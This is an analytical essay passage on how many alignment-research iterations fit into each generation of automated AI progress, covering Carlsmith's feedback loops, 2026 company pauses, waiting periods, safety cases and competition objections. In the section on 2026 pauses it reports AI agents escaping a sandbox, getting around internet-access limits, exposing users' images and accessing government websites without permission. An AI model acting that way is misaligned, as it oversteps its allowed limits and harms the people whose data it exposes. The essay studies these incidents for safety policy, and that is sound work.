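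In the bottom row, three of the six months stay fixed, and the other three shrink as fast as capability research speeds up:

alignment cycle time = 3 months + (3 months ÷ speed-up)

An iteration then takes 4.3 months in the second generation and 3.6 in the third, where the fixed part takes up 84% of the time. Even if AI did everything else instantly, an iteration would still take three months, and only two thirds of one would fit into the third generation. To complete a full iteration in that generation, researchers would have to cut the fixed part to about one month, or 18% of the original six months.

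Nobody has measured how large the fixed part is. It probably consists mostly of checking fixes and deciding whether to proceed. If it makes up a quarter of the work instead of half, 1.3 iterations fit into the second generation and 0.8 into the third. When less than one iteration fits, researchers have to finish it on a newer model, which may not show the same failure.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two interacting feedback loops, one for capabilities and one for safety. The capability loop is much the same as the software feedback loop. In the safety loop, developers use AI that is already safe to improve their safety work, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the next round.

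He defines the capability frontier as the most capable AI a developer has built, and the safety range as the levels of capability the developer knows how to handle safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. The safety loop can help by outpacing the capability loop, for instance through automated alignment research that expands the range quickly enough. It can also restrain the capability loop by helping people judge risks, reach agreements and enforce limits.

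Carlsmith notes that restraint also slows the safety loop, because developers who hold capabilities back go without the more capable AI that would have helped with safety. Companies have a commercial reason to use each new model to develop the next, but somebody has to decide to devote computing power and staff to safety. One of Carlsmith's practical worries is that companies won't invest enough in it.

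A commenter on the essay objected that every company has its own frontier and its own safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately kept the picture simple. The objection still matters for the table, which counts iterations at one company. A careful company could complete two iterations per generation while a less careful competitor completes none.

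### The timing problem

AI will probably become useful for alignment research around the same time as for capability research. Researchers have worried about this since at least 2023, because by the time AI makes alignment work three times as fast, superintelligence may be only months or a few years away. Carlsmith adds the worse possibility that the abilities needed for safety work arrive much later than those needed to automate capability research.

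Even a short delay in speeding up alignment work greatly reduces the number of iterations that fit. Suppose AI speeds up both fields equally, but alignment work gets each speed-up one generation late. The iteration counts for the three generations are then 1.75, 0.8 and 0.8. Researchers would complete less than one iteration in each generation after the first, even though AI could speed up every part of their work.

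A developer with a lead could stop improving capabilities once its AI was good at alignment research, then put all its computing power into that research. If its chips could run 15,000 AI researchers, each working 15 times as fast as a person, every month of the pause would provide as much labor as 15,000 people working for 15 months. The benefit would be much smaller if people had to check the results at human speed.

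Carlsmith suggests that if developers can exercise only limited restraint, the best time to use it may be the "sweet spot", when AI can radically improve safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The table gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. An extra month in the first generation adds 0.17 of an iteration. In the third generation, it adds 0.88 if alignment work has sped up as much as capability research, but only 0.28 if half of the work is fixed.

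He doesn't assume that a sweet spot exists. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or developers might pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit. He also doubts that pausing early necessarily leaves less room to pause later, since early pauses could give companies and governments practice that makes later ones easier. By contrast, a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment gives people good reason to doubt that anyone will slow down.

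### What a developer can change

The next table starts from the case in which half of the alignment work is fixed, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.1 | 0.6 | None |
| AI does its half of the work twice as fast | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | Computing power for capability research |
| Researchers do half of the fixed work in advance | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Staff time now, partly on the wrong problems |
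| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | 1.75 | 1.1 | 0.6 | About 8 days per generation |
| 90-day wait before using a new model for capability research | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.0 | About 50 days per generation |
| Six-month minimum interval, with the same capability step | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 months in total |

**More AI labor and computing power for safety** would take fairly little from other work. Doubling the 6% of research computing power that Anthropic used for safety in July would have taken only about 6% of the computing power its other projects used. In the third generation, though, these extra resources make almost no difference to the number of iterations, because the fixed half takes most of the time. Extra AI labor could still let researchers work on more failures in parallel.

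**Preparing in advance** has the same effect as faster AI in the first generation and a much larger effect in the third. Researchers could build benchmarks for known failures, test methods for checking AI's work, and divide open questions into well-defined problems for later AI systems. Companies could decide who must approve a new model and what evidence they need. The main risk is that people prepare for failures that never occur, while the important ones first appear in a future model.

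**Smaller capability steps** don't appear in the table because they add no time. Steps of one doubling instead of three would give researchers three times as many models in the same 17 months, with about a third as many iterations on each. Researchers would next test each fix on a model similar to the one they developed it on, and could more easily trace a new failure to a particular change. The company would have to pay for more training runs and evaluations. Smaller steps can also bring the endpoint closer, as in the worked estimate.

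**A minimum interval** works as the table suggests only if capability researchers also slow down enough to keep the step the same size. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which would control both the step and the interval. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favored.

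**A waiting period** is a weaker kind of minimum interval, because the company can continue capability research with its older models. In the central case, each generation makes research about 2.3 times as fast as the last, so a 90-day wait delays the next model by about 50 days. The wait also lets alignment researchers use the new model for 90 days before capability researchers can. This would partly reverse the timing problem, provided the new model is good at alignment research and its developers can trust its work.

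### Pauses in 2026

AI companies slowed their own work several times in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and later reported restarting it on August 28.

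Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, links this pause to several incidents. In one, an agent in a training task got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbots, which exposed users' images. In others, agents accessed government websites without permission. Later that month, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

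Anthropic went further on November 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed the base training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. He said no incident had prompted the delay to the training run.

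These pauses are short compared with a six-month alignment iteration. Two weeks is about 8% of one, and six weeks is about a quarter. The 14-day wait is too short to change any of the counts in the table. Amodei (2026) had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. That would be enough time for two to four six-month iterations. So far, companies have shown that they can pause some of their work for weeks, but they have not shown that they can do so for a full iteration.

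Delaying a training run also adds less time than it seems to if capability research continues. At Anthropic's recent pace, software doubles roughly every 1.5 to 2.3 months, so six more weeks of research could add 0.6 to 0.9 of a doubling to the next model. The real figure may be lower, because Anthropic moved some staff to security during the delay.

OpenAI has also adopted a condition based on evidence instead of a fixed number of weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Altman thinks older company safety policies focused too much on finished models and too little on what happens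 during development.

If a safety case had to show that earlier fixes still worked, training couldn't continue until researchers had completed the relevant iteration, however fast capabilities were improving. A fixed wait could end before they finished. But a company that assesses its own safety cases may accept weak evidence when a competitor is close, and alignment researchers don't yet agree on what strong evidence would look like.

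On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed similar conditions for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model crossed a capability threshold. A cap would also limit how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, and it would rise as confidence in alignment grew. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from step-by-step reasoning.

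### The competition objection

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead without slowing anyone else. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The size of a lead also limits how long a pause can usefully last. Even at the third generation's pace of 3.6 months per iteration, a company three months ahead could complete only about 0.8 of an iteration before a competitor caught up.

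Altman and Brockman want common safety standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI had already gone further in June, proposing an international organization that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, with government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States.

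Governments have been less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Since then, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this is far from an agreement to slow down. The companies haven't settled on terms either. In October, Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

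Some critics think the companies are asking for far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help on safety research. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

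In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. At one 14-day wait per generation, Anthropic would wait only 84 days in total.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei and Lifland's underlying disagreement is about how much alignment work remains, and counting how many iterations fit into an interval can't settle that. An extra year or two could be decisive if a few more iterations would be enough, but if researchers need dozens, no single company can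 gain enough time by itself.

### Lost benefits and wasted time

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A year's delay could therefore mean that many people die of diseases AI would have helped cure.

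An extra year would lengthen the central case from 17 months to 29, and two extra years would lengthen it to about 41, the same as at a steady pace. The slowdown Amodei describes would therefore cancel much or all of the speedup from automated research, but progress would be no slower than the recent rate. Altman accepts that safety cases and monitoring slow things down, and thinks they are well worth the delay.

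Another objection is that companies might waste the extra time. Amodei raises it himself, and considers it the main reason a pause would have made little sense in 2023. An open letter that year called for a pause of at least six months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have real failures to work on. He would use the extra time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside models), more testing and running the company's operations more carefully.

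So far, the clearest results have been in security. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay. This work matters for alignment too, because thieves could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards, and escaped agents could do harm before anyone had studied them. But these fixes don't count as alignment iterations, because Anthropic could make thousands of them without learning why a model misbehaves.

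Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a pause took place as described. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself decides when its safety work is finished. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a base training run by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches believes that the company did change its schedule.

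The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A better method of training models to follow instructions could be classified either way, because it may make a model both more obedient and more useful. Evaluators with the same access as employees, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could review these decisions. They could also count the alignment failures the company found, explained, fixed and rechecked during a pause, which would be a better measure of what the extra time achieved than the number of weeks.
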